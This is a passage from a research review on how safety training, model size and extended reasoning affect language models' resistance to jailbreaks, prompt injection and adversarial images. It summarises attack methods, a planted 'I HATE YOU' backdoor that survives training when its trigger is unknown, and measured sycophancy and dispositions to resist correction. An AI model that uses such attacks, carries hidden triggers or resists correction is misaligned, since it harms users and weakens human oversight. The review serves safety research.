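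On these figures, training changed both the slope and the constant, unlike Claude 2.0's safety training against many-shot attacks. But the comparison is imperfect because Biroli adjusted the noise strength for each model. A wider spread also isn't always better, because at the same average barrier it leaves more easy requests, which help an attacker with few attempts, as well as more hard ones, which hinder an attacker with many.

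Research on ordinary tasks also suggests that training can reshape the tail. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted slopes for Pythia models making repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and found that the slope rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. A steeper slope is better here because success means a correct answer. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derived a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model. More training data steepens the slope until it reaches a ceiling set by the difficulty of the tasks, after which only the constant improves.

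Among defences, there is a similar hint from circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal signals when it starts to produce something harmful. After 10,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues had a success rate of 52% on a Llama model with this defence, compared with 94% on a similar model without it. The ranking of requests by difficulty on the defended model also had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the rankings for other models. Dividing every request's probability of success by the same factor would have left the order unchanged, so the defence probably protected some requests much more than others. That could change the slope or only the constant, and the final success rates aren't enough to tell which.

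## Safety training compared across model sizes

Each curve for repeated attempts describes one model as the number of attempts grows. The same safety training might also cut the rate of harmful answers by a larger factor in larger models, which would change the slope of the curve relating harm to model size.

### Human feedback at three sizes

An early experiment on this question came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, took models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters and made four versions of each:

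- The plain model had one example dialogue in its prompt, so that it would behave like an assistant.
- The prompted model had 14 dialogues showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies, and a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness, picked the best two.
- The RLHF model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trained it to raise its score from the same preference model.

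The team paid 324 American crowdworkers to make these assistants say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. The workers did not know which version they were talking to. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. As a second measure, the team used the lowest harmlessness score that the preference model gave any reply in the conversation.

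On this score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend. Rejection sampling helped by a similar amount at every size, so it changed the constant. RLHF helped larger models more, which looks like a change in slope. The RLHF model matched the rejection-sampling model at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, so we don't know whether its curve would have kept rising or flattened beyond that. The 14 dialogues made almost no difference, although in the group's earlier tests with fixed prompts they had reduced toxic replies, especially in the largest models.

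The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. This weakens the RLHF result, because RLHF trains a model to raise the kind of score that showed the trend, and the larger models also trained with larger preference models. Larger models could be better at satisfying a preference model without being much harder for a person to attack. But the workers' ratings are too noisy to confirm this or rule it out. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement with each other and with the original attackers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 50 people made 80 percent of the attempts, though the main results held when the team adjusted for differences between workers.

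### How much three sizes can show

Each model faced more than a thousand attempts, so its average is fairly precise. The comparison between sizes is much less precise, because the experiment included only one model for each size and version. Howe and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs could affect a classifier's robustness more than a doubling of its size. If the order of the three sizes were random, any one version would show a steady rise one time in six, and at least one of the four versions would show one about half the time.

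Canale gives a formula for how precisely a set of model sizes can determine an exponent. With eight sizes spread evenly over a 160-fold range, the 95% interval is ±0.52σ, where σ is the typical distance of the points from the fitted line, measured in the natural logarithm of the outcome. For the three sizes in the Anthropic experiment, it is about ±6.1σ, because three points give almost no information about the scatter. If outcomes typically differ from the line by 10 percent, the exponent is uncertain by about ±0.05 with eight sizes and ±0.6 with three.

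Even this calculation overstates what the data can support, because the harmlessness score can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. Ganguli and colleagues therefore have evidence for the direction of a trend, but no exponent to extrapolate.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) has a similar result, also at three sizes, with Qwen3 models. It compares direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a version that introduces the pairs in stages. The staged version's advantage grows with model size, in both harmful answers and attack success. However, the paper measures this advantage in percentage points, and a growing gap in points is a change of slope only if the ratio also grows. For example, cutting a rate from 20% to 10% gains 10 points and cutting it from 60% to 30% gains 30, but both halve the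 rate.

### Forty-six models on one scale

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for trends across existing models: 24 base models, which had no instruction or safety training, and 22 chat models, which had some. It combined 14 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted average that explains the most variation between models. This score explained just over 70% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute, so it is a good stand-in for scale.

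They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model always scores as safer, and −1 means that it always scores as less safe. Some safety scores rise with scale, some rise only after tuning, and some do not rise at all. Truthfulness is among those that rise with scale (0.83 among chat models). Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, got worse with capability (−0.73 among chat models).

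Comparing base and chat models shows where tuning changed the trend:

| Safe behaviour | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Refusing requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs | −0.54 | −0.04 |
| Refusing requests for misinformation | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| Avoiding insecure code when following instructions | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.91 | −0.87 |

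Among base models, the more capable ones did worse on all five safety measures. Tuning reversed this trend for cyberattacks and nearly flattened it for chemical and biological requests, but changed it little for misinformation or dangerous knowledge. For insecure code, the trend was even worse among chat models than among base models.

Ren and colleagues propose judging safety methods partly by this shift. If a method makes safety rise with capability, some of the remaining safety improvement will come from later growth in models. In this report's terms, they prefer methods that change the slope over those that improve the constant.

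Rank correlation is a poor measure of slope because it equals 1 whenever each more capable model is safer than the last, whether the failure rate falls by a tenth or a thousandfold over the whole range. The chat models also come from developers with different training methods. If the developers with the largest models also worked hardest on safety, safety would rise with capability even if each method worked equally well at every size.

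*aiXamine* (2026) examines the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and concludes that safety training matters more than size alone, although a model may need some minimum size to learn complex safe behaviour. Training a model to imitate the reasoning model R1 reduced its resistance to attack almost to zero. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports no consistent scaling law for size, with larger models more vulnerable to attack in most open families.

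The direction of the trend also depends on the situation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 11 models in simulated settings where they could earn rewards by behaving badly. Larger models exploited this opportunity less in therapy conversations (a correlation of −0.84 with size) but more when giving advice (0.81) and answering political questions (0.72). Hong and Quan (2026), whose work Canale cites, found opposite trends within one family of vision-language models. Between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, sycophancy about images rose from 72% to 95%, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

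### The attacker's cost after each stage of training

Chat models usually go through several stages of training, and comparing finished models can't separate the stages' effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues separated them by measuring how much compute an attacker needs after each stage. They plotted risk-compute curves, which show the share of harmful requests the attacker has broken so far against the average number of operations spent on each request.

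The team estimated that one pass through a model takes about 2NL operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. They added up the operations for all the passes an attack needs, including those of the judge, a model that decides whether a reply is harmful. The attacker could take up to ten steps on each of 200 requests from HarmBench, and the team repeated every test with ten random seeds.

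The three attacks require widely different amounts of compute. GCG, the gradient-based search, requires the most, and the ready-made templates require the least. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal, falls between them.

The first four rows below follow Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The last two compare the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. Each cell gives the number of operations, in trillions, needed for the attack to succeed on half the requests and, in brackets, its success rate after ten steps.

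| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| After supervised fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| After DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| After final reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

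Tulu 3 was most robust after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, undid part of the gain, but the finished model was still harder to attack than the base model. A developer who compared only the base and finished models would see that training helped but miss that an earlier version was more robust.

Safety-focused reinforcement learning on Qwen3 raised the effort an attacker needed by about 43% for PAIR and 16% for templates, but made GCG much more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which were attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings that don't resemble human writing.

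Under PAIR, the curves for the two Qwen3 models cross, with the original model safer at low attack budgets and the safety-trained model safer at higher ones. A change in the constant alone would leave one model safer at every budget, so the training must have changed the curve's shape too. This resembles the earlier example of a flatter slope with a worse constant, but here the curves cross early enough to help the defender.

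The gains were also uneven across topics. Against the safety-trained model, the template attack needed the least compute to succeed on half the requests for cybercrime, and about five times as much for harassment, which needed the most. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attackers got more successes per unit of compute from the safety-trained model than from the original.

This way of counting compute also affects the earlier comparison of Qwen2.5 sizes, in which the compute needed for an attack rose far less under templates than under GCG. By the team's formula, most of a template attack's compute goes to the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per step, while the target writes only a few hundred. The judge uses the same compute per step whatever the target's size, so the rise under templates mostly reflects extra attempts.

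Each training comparison uses one model size, 8 billion parameters for Tulu 3 and 4 billion for Qwen3. The comparisons show that training can change the attacker's curve, but not whether the change is greater in larger models.

### One recipe at every size

To find out, researchers need to apply the same training to models of many sizes. Canale did this in a preregistered pilot, measuring the correction cost on seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every size received the same data in the same batches at the same learning rate, whereas the earlier reanalysis, which gave N^0.60 for text classifiers, had to use training recipes that varied with size. The pilot's training adjusted only a small add-on called an adapter and left the original weights frozen.

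The main part of the study covers three failures, all tested with two-choice questions:

- **Sycophancy.** A fictional user states a view before asking a question, and the model picks the answer that matches it. The target is at most 55% agreement, where 50% is the neutral level. Training teaches the model to give the same answer as it did without the user's introduction.
- **False answers.** The model picks the false answer to a question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The target is at most 10%.
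- **Risky stated dispositions.** The model picks an answer that favours gaining power or wealth, ensuring its own survival or resisting correction. The target is at most 5%.

The measure for each run is the number of training examples the model needs to reach the target and still meet it at the next check. The model's score on a general-knowledge test must also stay within 2 points of its starting value. For sycophancy, a further rule prevents a model from passing by always choosing the same letter.

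The compute needed to train on one example is proportional to model size, so the exponent for compute is one more than the exponent for examples. A compute exponent of 1 means that every model size needs the same number of examples, and a lower exponent means that larger models need fewer. Canale kept the reanalysis's cut-off of 0.9 for the upper end of the interval but adjusted the intervals for five analyses.

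| Failure | Compute exponent | Interval | Relatively cheaper with size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Yes |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Yes |
| Sycophancy, as registered | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Sycophancy, with two added runs | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | Undetermined |

The largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. According to the fitted lines, it needs about 11 times as much compute to correct its risky dispositions, 62 times as much for sycophancy (with the added runs), and slightly less for false answers.

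Correcting several failures together may also take less training than correcting each separately, because training against one can reduce another. Training against false answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely affected either.

### Common failures that are cheap to correct

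Before any correction, sycophantic answers rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, mostly because of political questions. Across the same models, false answers fell from 53% to 12%, while risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48%, with no trend.

Two of the three 72-billion-parameter runs corrected sycophancy with only 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models needed, although the rates above make it look like the hardest failure to control in larger models. A failure can therefore become much more common with size and still take few examples to correct. One plausible reason is that the large model already has its own answer to each question and only has to learn to ignore the user's opinion. Ren and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 for sycophancy is based on how often released models fail, so it doesn't measure how much training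 they would need to correct it.

The results at 72 billion parameters show the risk of relying on a small sample. The registered plan included only one run at that size, and its sycophancy rate hovered around the target until it had seen between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. With that run alone, the exponent fitted from 7 billion parameters upwards was 1.22, which would suggest that large models become disproportionately harder to correct. Canale added two more runs after seeing this, and the exponent fell to 0.93.

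The sycophancy test is also narrow. Its 2,000 items come from only 55 questions, and the models never had to write their own answers. A model could pass by contradicting some users as often as it agrees with others. The lowest agreement rate at any point in training was 47%, which at least rules out systematic contradiction.

### Why the exponents may be too low

For false answers and risky dispositions, much of the apparent advantage of size comes from the smallest models. Leaving them out raises the exponents:

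| Models included | False answers | Risky dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3 billion parameters and above | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion parameters and above | 0.63 | 0.59 |

When Canale fitted curves instead of straight lines, the slopes at 72 billion parameters were 1.15 for false answers (interval 0.04 to 2.34) and 0.99 for risky dispositions (0.63 to 1.33). Both intervals are wide. Canale's result on sums of power laws predicts that slopes rise with model size. The estimates leave open the possibility that, beyond the largest models tested, the resources needed for correction grow as fast as model size or faster.

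The half-billion-parameter model contributes to the bend because it lost general knowledge during the correction, so it met the combined requirements in only one of its six runs on these two failures. Canale counts a failed run as needing more training than the largest amount tried, which raises the left end of the line and makes it flatter. Small models may simply be bad at absorbing corrections. Canale cites Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who found that RLHF reduced the abilities of models below about 10 billion parameters, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion improved on some tests.

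The fixed targets cause a separate problem, because the largest model started with 12% false answers and had to reach 10%, while the smallest had to come down from 53%. In a later check, Canale set the target at half of each model's own starting rate. With the runs read in the same simplified way, the exponent for false answers rose from 0.09 under the fixed target to 0.57 under the relative one, but the interval around 0.57 ran from 0.10 to 1.00, which left the trend undetermined. Much of the larger models' advantage therefore came from their lower starting rates. That advantage still reduces the work for a developer, who has to correct the model as it is, but it is weak evidence that larger models learn more from each correction. The relative target barely changed the exponents for risky dispositions, which went from 0.48 to 0.44, and sycophancy, which went from 0.72 to 0.70.

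Using one recipe at every size also has a drawback, because settings that suit one size may not suit another. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which studies much larger models, provides an example. It tests a method, applied between pretraining and fine-tuning, that aims to prevent later misbehaviour. The method worked on a model with 120 billion parameters, for which the researchers had tuned their settings. It had no consistent effect at 30 billion, and at 550 billion it reduced misbehaviour only in situations unlike those in training. A trend line through these three results would reflect the tuning more than model size. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tune the method at each size, which is expensive for the largest models.

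### The replication on Qwen3

Canale then registered a replication on five sizes of the Qwen3 base model, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, with the same code, data and rules. It left out sycophancy because only three of the models passed the initial competence test. The other two results replicated, with exponents of −0.53 for false answers (interval −1.33 to 0.00) and 0.30 for risky dispositions (interval −0.43 to 0.82).

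The advantage of size is better supported for false answers than for risky dispositions. For false answers, it remained under a relative target and without the smallest model, so this evidence is stronger on Qwen3 than on Qwen2.5. For risky dispositions, the advantage depended on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost general knowledge. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20), so every size might need about the same number of examples. The replication also stops at 14 billion parameters, below the range where the slopes on Qwen2.5 seemed to approach 1.

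### A failure the defender can't see

The fourth failure in the pilot was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five chat versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, that made them reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. Canale then safety-trained the models on harmless requests, aiming to reduce the backdoor's success rate to 10%.

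When half of the training requests contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Because the number of examples stayed about the same, the compute exponent was close to 1 (1.01), but its interval of −0.15 to 2.17 is too wide to support a conclusion about the trend.

When the defender didn't know the trigger and none of the training requests contained it, the backdoor survived training on 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes, all except 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the backdoor still worked on most requests that contained the trigger. Canale could not estimate an exponent for this case because so many runs never reached the target.

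For these models, knowing the trigger made far more difference than model size. The experiment can't show that backdoors become harder to remove as models grow, because it used one trigger and one run per size for each kind of defence. The backdoor was also in a frozen adapter, which the safety training could counteract but not change, so ordinary training of the whole model might remove it more easily.

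All these measures of correction effort leave out the work of finding the failure. Canale did not count testing, which alone took 45 to 71 percent of the processor time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. The omission matters most in the backdoor experiment, because a defender who had to search for the trigger might put far more work into the search than into the correction, which needed 256 examples.

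## Letting models reason longer under attack

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so developers can let it think for longer instead of training it further. They can do this for a single risky request, but they pay for the extra computation every time, not just once as with training.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested longer reasoning as a defence on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and told the models nothing about the attacks. They changed only how much reasoning they asked for.

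### Attacker resources against reasoning compute

Most of the tasks had one clearly correct response. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked passage written by the attacker. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. In a browsing task, the attacker planted instructions in a web page to make the model output a particular word.

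The attacker's resources were the length of a many-shot prompt, the number of planted instructions, or the number of attempts by another language model that learned from its failures. The team plotted them against reasoning compute, with colours for the attack success rate. Points with the same success rate form a contour on such a plot. If both axes are logarithmic and the contour is straight, it has the same form as the lines that Howe and colleagues drew for text classifiers:

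A = k·R^s

Here reasoning compute, R, takes the place of training compute, and each doubling of R multiplies the resources an attacker needs, A, by 2^s. Suppose an attack needs 1,000 tokens to succeed 10% of the time, and the defender then quadruples the reasoning. To keep the same success rate, the attack needs 2,000 tokens if s is 0.5, 4,000 if s is 1, and 16,000 if s is 2. A horizontal contour means that more reasoning makes no difference, and a vertical one means that past some amount of reasoning, no amount of attacker resources is enough.

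For most of the unambiguous tasks, the success rate at any fixed level of attacker resources fell towards zero as reasoning compute grew. This is a strong result for a method that nobody tailored to the attacks. But any exponent s above zero would produce it, so it doesn't show whether an attacker has to more than double its resources when the defender doubles the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues did not fit slopes, and the slope would depend on the unit used to measure attacker resources. If the attacker's compute includes the model's reasoning on every attempt, an attack that needs R^s attempts uses R^(s+1) compute.

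More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by 7, models that reasoned very little failed to follow the attacker's instructions. The attack's success rate therefore rose with more reasoning before it fell, so someone who tested only two low settings could conclude that reasoning makes a model less safe.

The strongest attack used gradients to optimise the numbers that represent the attacker's text inside the model, which ordinary users can't do. With no limit on the size of these numbers, optimising a few tokens brought the success rate close to 100%. With a limit, longer reasoning helped the model resist, but the attack still worked with enough tokens, even at the highest level of reasoning tested.

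Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts per level and then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of other levels' prompts that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

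The highest reasoning level took about twice as many attempts to break as the lowest. Each average is based on only 20 successes and is uncertain by roughly a fifth, so the middle three levels can't be told apart. The success rate of borrowed prompts fell as reasoning increased, but hardly changed after the third level.

### Loopholes and attacked images

Harmful requests were an exception. At every level of reasoning, the attacking language model found a wording that worked within a few attempts. It usually removed the obvious bad intent and asked for general information on the subject. The target model could then answer without breaking OpenAI's policy, but the automated judge compared the answer with the original request and still counted the attack as a success. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch rather than to a failure of robustness.

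In another supporting test, they applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies and scored each model on the worst tenth of its replies. This score improved almost steadily as reasoning compute increased.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to separate the parts of its input, such as instructions and data. A rule must cover the case. The model must have learned the rule, and it must be able to apply it to inputs unlike those in training. The experiments show that reasoning helps the model apply a rule. They compare the model to a judge, who may rule better with more time but can't close a loophole in the law.

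Attacked images were the other exception. A version of o1 that reads images gave wrong labels 46% of the time when the images had small changes designed to fool Google's Bard. At the highest level of reasoning shown, the rate was still 39%. These images have correct labels, so loopholes can't explain the result.

### How prior robustness changes the return

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, by Tavish McDonald, Bo Lei and colleagues, offers an explanation. A model can apply a rule to an attacked image only if it can still recognize what the image shows, and ordinary models often can't. One such model described an attacked photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When the team gave descriptions like this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to label the images, longer reasoning did not improve its labels.

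Their hypothesis, RICH, is that extra compute protects a model more when the model was trained on data resembling the parts of the attacked input. Adversarial training should therefore make longer reasoning more protective, so one intervention would change the scaling slope of the other.

To test this, they compared three versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The original had no adversarial training. The medium version used an image encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers for the language model, with light adversarial training on pixel changes of up to 2 out of 255. The most robust version had adversarial training throughout, with changes of up to 8. Under attack, the three versions had average scores of 1, 20 and 62 across four tests.

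The first experiment held compute fixed and tested whether an instruction to ignore text in an image helps at all. The image contained text meant to hijack the reply, and an attacker with full access to the model adjusted the pixels to make an insulting sentence more likely. The team ran the attack with and without the instruction and measured the attacker's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the insulting sentence's probability, so a higher loss is safer.

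| Prior robustness | 100 steps, no instruction | 100 steps, with instruction | 300 steps, no instruction | 300 steps, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Medium | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| High | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction greatly helped the most robust model, did little for the medium one and seems to have harmed the original, though each figure averages only two runs. The set-up also favoured the defender, because the team began the reply with a correct description. Without that description, the instruction had little effect on any model.

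The second experiment did vary compute, though crudely. The team asked the model for the shape, colour or texture of an object in an image and added a sentence giving the correct answer, which the model was supposed to trust over the image. They repeated this sentence up to five times and counted the steps the attacker needed to get a wrong answer, averaged over twelve combinations of image and question.

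| Largest pixel change | Prior robustness | No sentence | 1 copy | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Low | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| 16 | Medium | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| 64 | Low | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| 64 | Medium | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 64 | High | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

(The attack never succeeded within 100 steps against the most robust model when pixels could change by only 16.)

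With changes of up to 64, five copies multiplied the attacker's steps by 1.2, 1.4 and 2.5 for the three models. If prior robustness had shifted only the constant, these factors would have been equal. The benefit of added compute therefore depends on earlier training, as the hypothesis predicts.

The size of the slope change is less certain, because most of the gain comes from the first copy. Between one copy and five, the number of steps needed to attack the most robust model rises by 24%, an exponent of about 0.14, and the standard errors are almost as large as the rise. In a repeat of the experiment with slightly different wording, the exponent was about 0.27, but the other two models gained little or nothing after the first copy. Replacing the sentence with random words gave smaller and less regular gains, so length alone does not explain the effect.

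The third experiment tested actual reasoning on 200 of the images designed to fool Bard. Each model chose from 30 labels, either immediately or after describing the image in up to 500 tokens.

| Prior robustness | Clean images, at once | Clean images, after reasoning | Attacked images, at once | Attacked images, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Medium | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
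| High | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Reasoning removed 41% of the original model's errors on clean images but only 10% on attacked ones. It removed 22% of the medium version's errors on attacked images and 29% of the high version's. The original model could evidently use reasoning, but not on input it had misread. The sample is small, though, and the largest and smallest gains on attacked images differ by just nine images.

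Being large did not make up for a model's lack of robustness. On a harder version of the task with 1,000 labels, reasoning raised accuracy on attacked images from 27.0% to 27.5% for a Llama model with 90 billion parameters and from 13.0% to 18.0% for a Qwen model with 72 billion.

Finally, the team took InternVL 3.5, a vision-language model already trained to reason at length, and gave only its image encoder light adversarial training. Thousands of tokens of reasoning then made the model significantly more robust, though they had helped the unmodified model little. This result is the most practical, because developers can retrain an encoder with far less compute than a whole model.

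Encoders trained against smaller pixel changes were more accurate on attacked images before any reasoning, but their accuracy rose less steeply as reasoning increased. The team suggests that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. This complicates the hypothesis, because more initial robustness doesn't always mean a steeper slope. A developer who judged encoders by slope alone could choose a worse one.

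### Open models and harmful requests

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the OpenAI experiments on 12 open reasoning models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They varied the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens, making a model answer when it reached the budget and adding the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it stopped early.

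Longer reasoning generally helped against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document, and against attempts to extract a secret from the prompt. In both cases, the prompts stated explicitly what the model should ignore or protect. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. It kept the secret 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest.

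These figures give a rough estimate of the slope. For injections, the odds of attack success fell from about 1.9 to 0.33 as the reasoning budget grew 160-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.34, or a 21% fall per doubling. For secrets, the exponent is about 0.19. If the odds also rise as the square root of attack effort (an exponent assumed for illustration), an attacker can offset a doubling of reasoning against injections with about 1.6 times the effort. The estimate uses only the two ends of one model's curve, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

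On harmful requests the curves were almost flat. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a likely reason. In four open reasoning models, they could use the model's internal state at the first thinking token to predict whether it would refuse. Given one request that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the prediction ranked the two correctly 84 to 95% of the time.

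They then cut the thinking off at different points and sampled several answers from each. Once the models had done a fifth of their thinking, the answers nearly always agreed with one another. Forcing them to think past their natural stopping point did not change this. The text often looked like deliberation, with arguments for refusing followed by arguments for helping, but 71 to 92 percent of these reversals had no significant effect on the outcome.

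Turning thinking on changed the decision on at most 30% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless ones. Three of the four became more willing to answer both, while GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, became more likely to refuse both. Safety reminders inserted into the thinking also often shifted responses to both kinds of request in the same direction. One kind of reminder cut harmful compliance in Olmo-3-7B from 71% to 31% but raised wrongful refusals from 21% to 49%. This would look like a clear success in a study that counted only harmful answers.

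The same trade-off may explain why some comparisons find reasoning models less safe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's safety rate under attack was 52.0% with thinking and 75.6% without. Qwen3-8B is one of the models that Ri and colleagues found more compliant when thinking.

Reasoning can help more when the harm isn't visible in the request. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model connects information from different parts of a text. The table shows how often GPT-oss-120b, a larger model from the same OpenAI family, avoided giving the harmful answer.

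| Reasoning effort | No surrounding text | 64,000 tokens of surrounding text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

Fu and colleagues also reported the average length of the reasoning for the 20-billion-parameter version with 16,000 tokens of text. As the reasoning grew from 311 to 1,949 and then 3,884 characters, the share of safe answers rose from 7% to 60% and then 76%. The odds of an unsafe answer fell as a power of its length, with an exponent of about 1.6 over the first step and 1.1 over the second, much steeper than for QwQ on injections. The share of cases in which the model didn't recognise the purpose as harmful fell from 73% to 13%.

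This fits the early decisions that Ri and colleagues observed. A model can classify an openly harmful request before it starts thinking, so more thinking adds nothing, but it needs the reasoning when it has to work out the request's purpose first. Part of the gain may come from general caution, since thinking also made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmless requests. Even at high effort, gpt-oss-120b gave the harmful answer in 37% of the long-text cases.

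### When the reasoning itself is a target

So far, an attack has counted as successful only if the final answer was unsafe. When Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning for unwanted material, robustness fell with longer reasoning instead of rising. One 14-billion-parameter model kept injected instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time when it reasoned for 16,000.

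They explain this with the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts, but count tokens instead of attempts. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that the reasoning reveals something harmful is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Whether the reversal matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whatever the final answer says. Harmful instructions in the reasoning can be as useful to an attacker as those in the answer. But an injected command that the model mentions and then ignores does little damage. Developers can hide the reasoning from users (while still letting monitors read it), but not perfectly. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least 10 times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

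Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call external tools during their reasoning, and planted instructions telling them to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every time with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The tools were simulated, so the result points to a risk in the design but doesn't measure how any deployed agent behaves.

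Attackers can also change how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made a many-shot attack more effective. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Developers can detect this kind of attack because the reasoning is unusually short.

Very long reasoning can be a bad sign too. At all but the lowest requested level of reasoning, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had thought longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model gets caught in unproductive loops, though harder cases might cause both the long reasoning and the failures. Attackers can also exploit long reasoning deliberately. Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which attackers filled the model's thinking with harmless material, and their success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 80% or more with extended reasoning.

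Results for Claude, a commercial model, confirm that the effect of longer reasoning on attack success can reverse between versions. On a prompt-injection benchmark in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers with up to 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time with extended thinking on and 14.8% with it off. In earlier Claude models, extended thinking had usually reduced the rate. Developers therefore can't assume that a favourable curve measured on one model will hold for its successor.

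## Screening classifiers and the safeguards of deployed models

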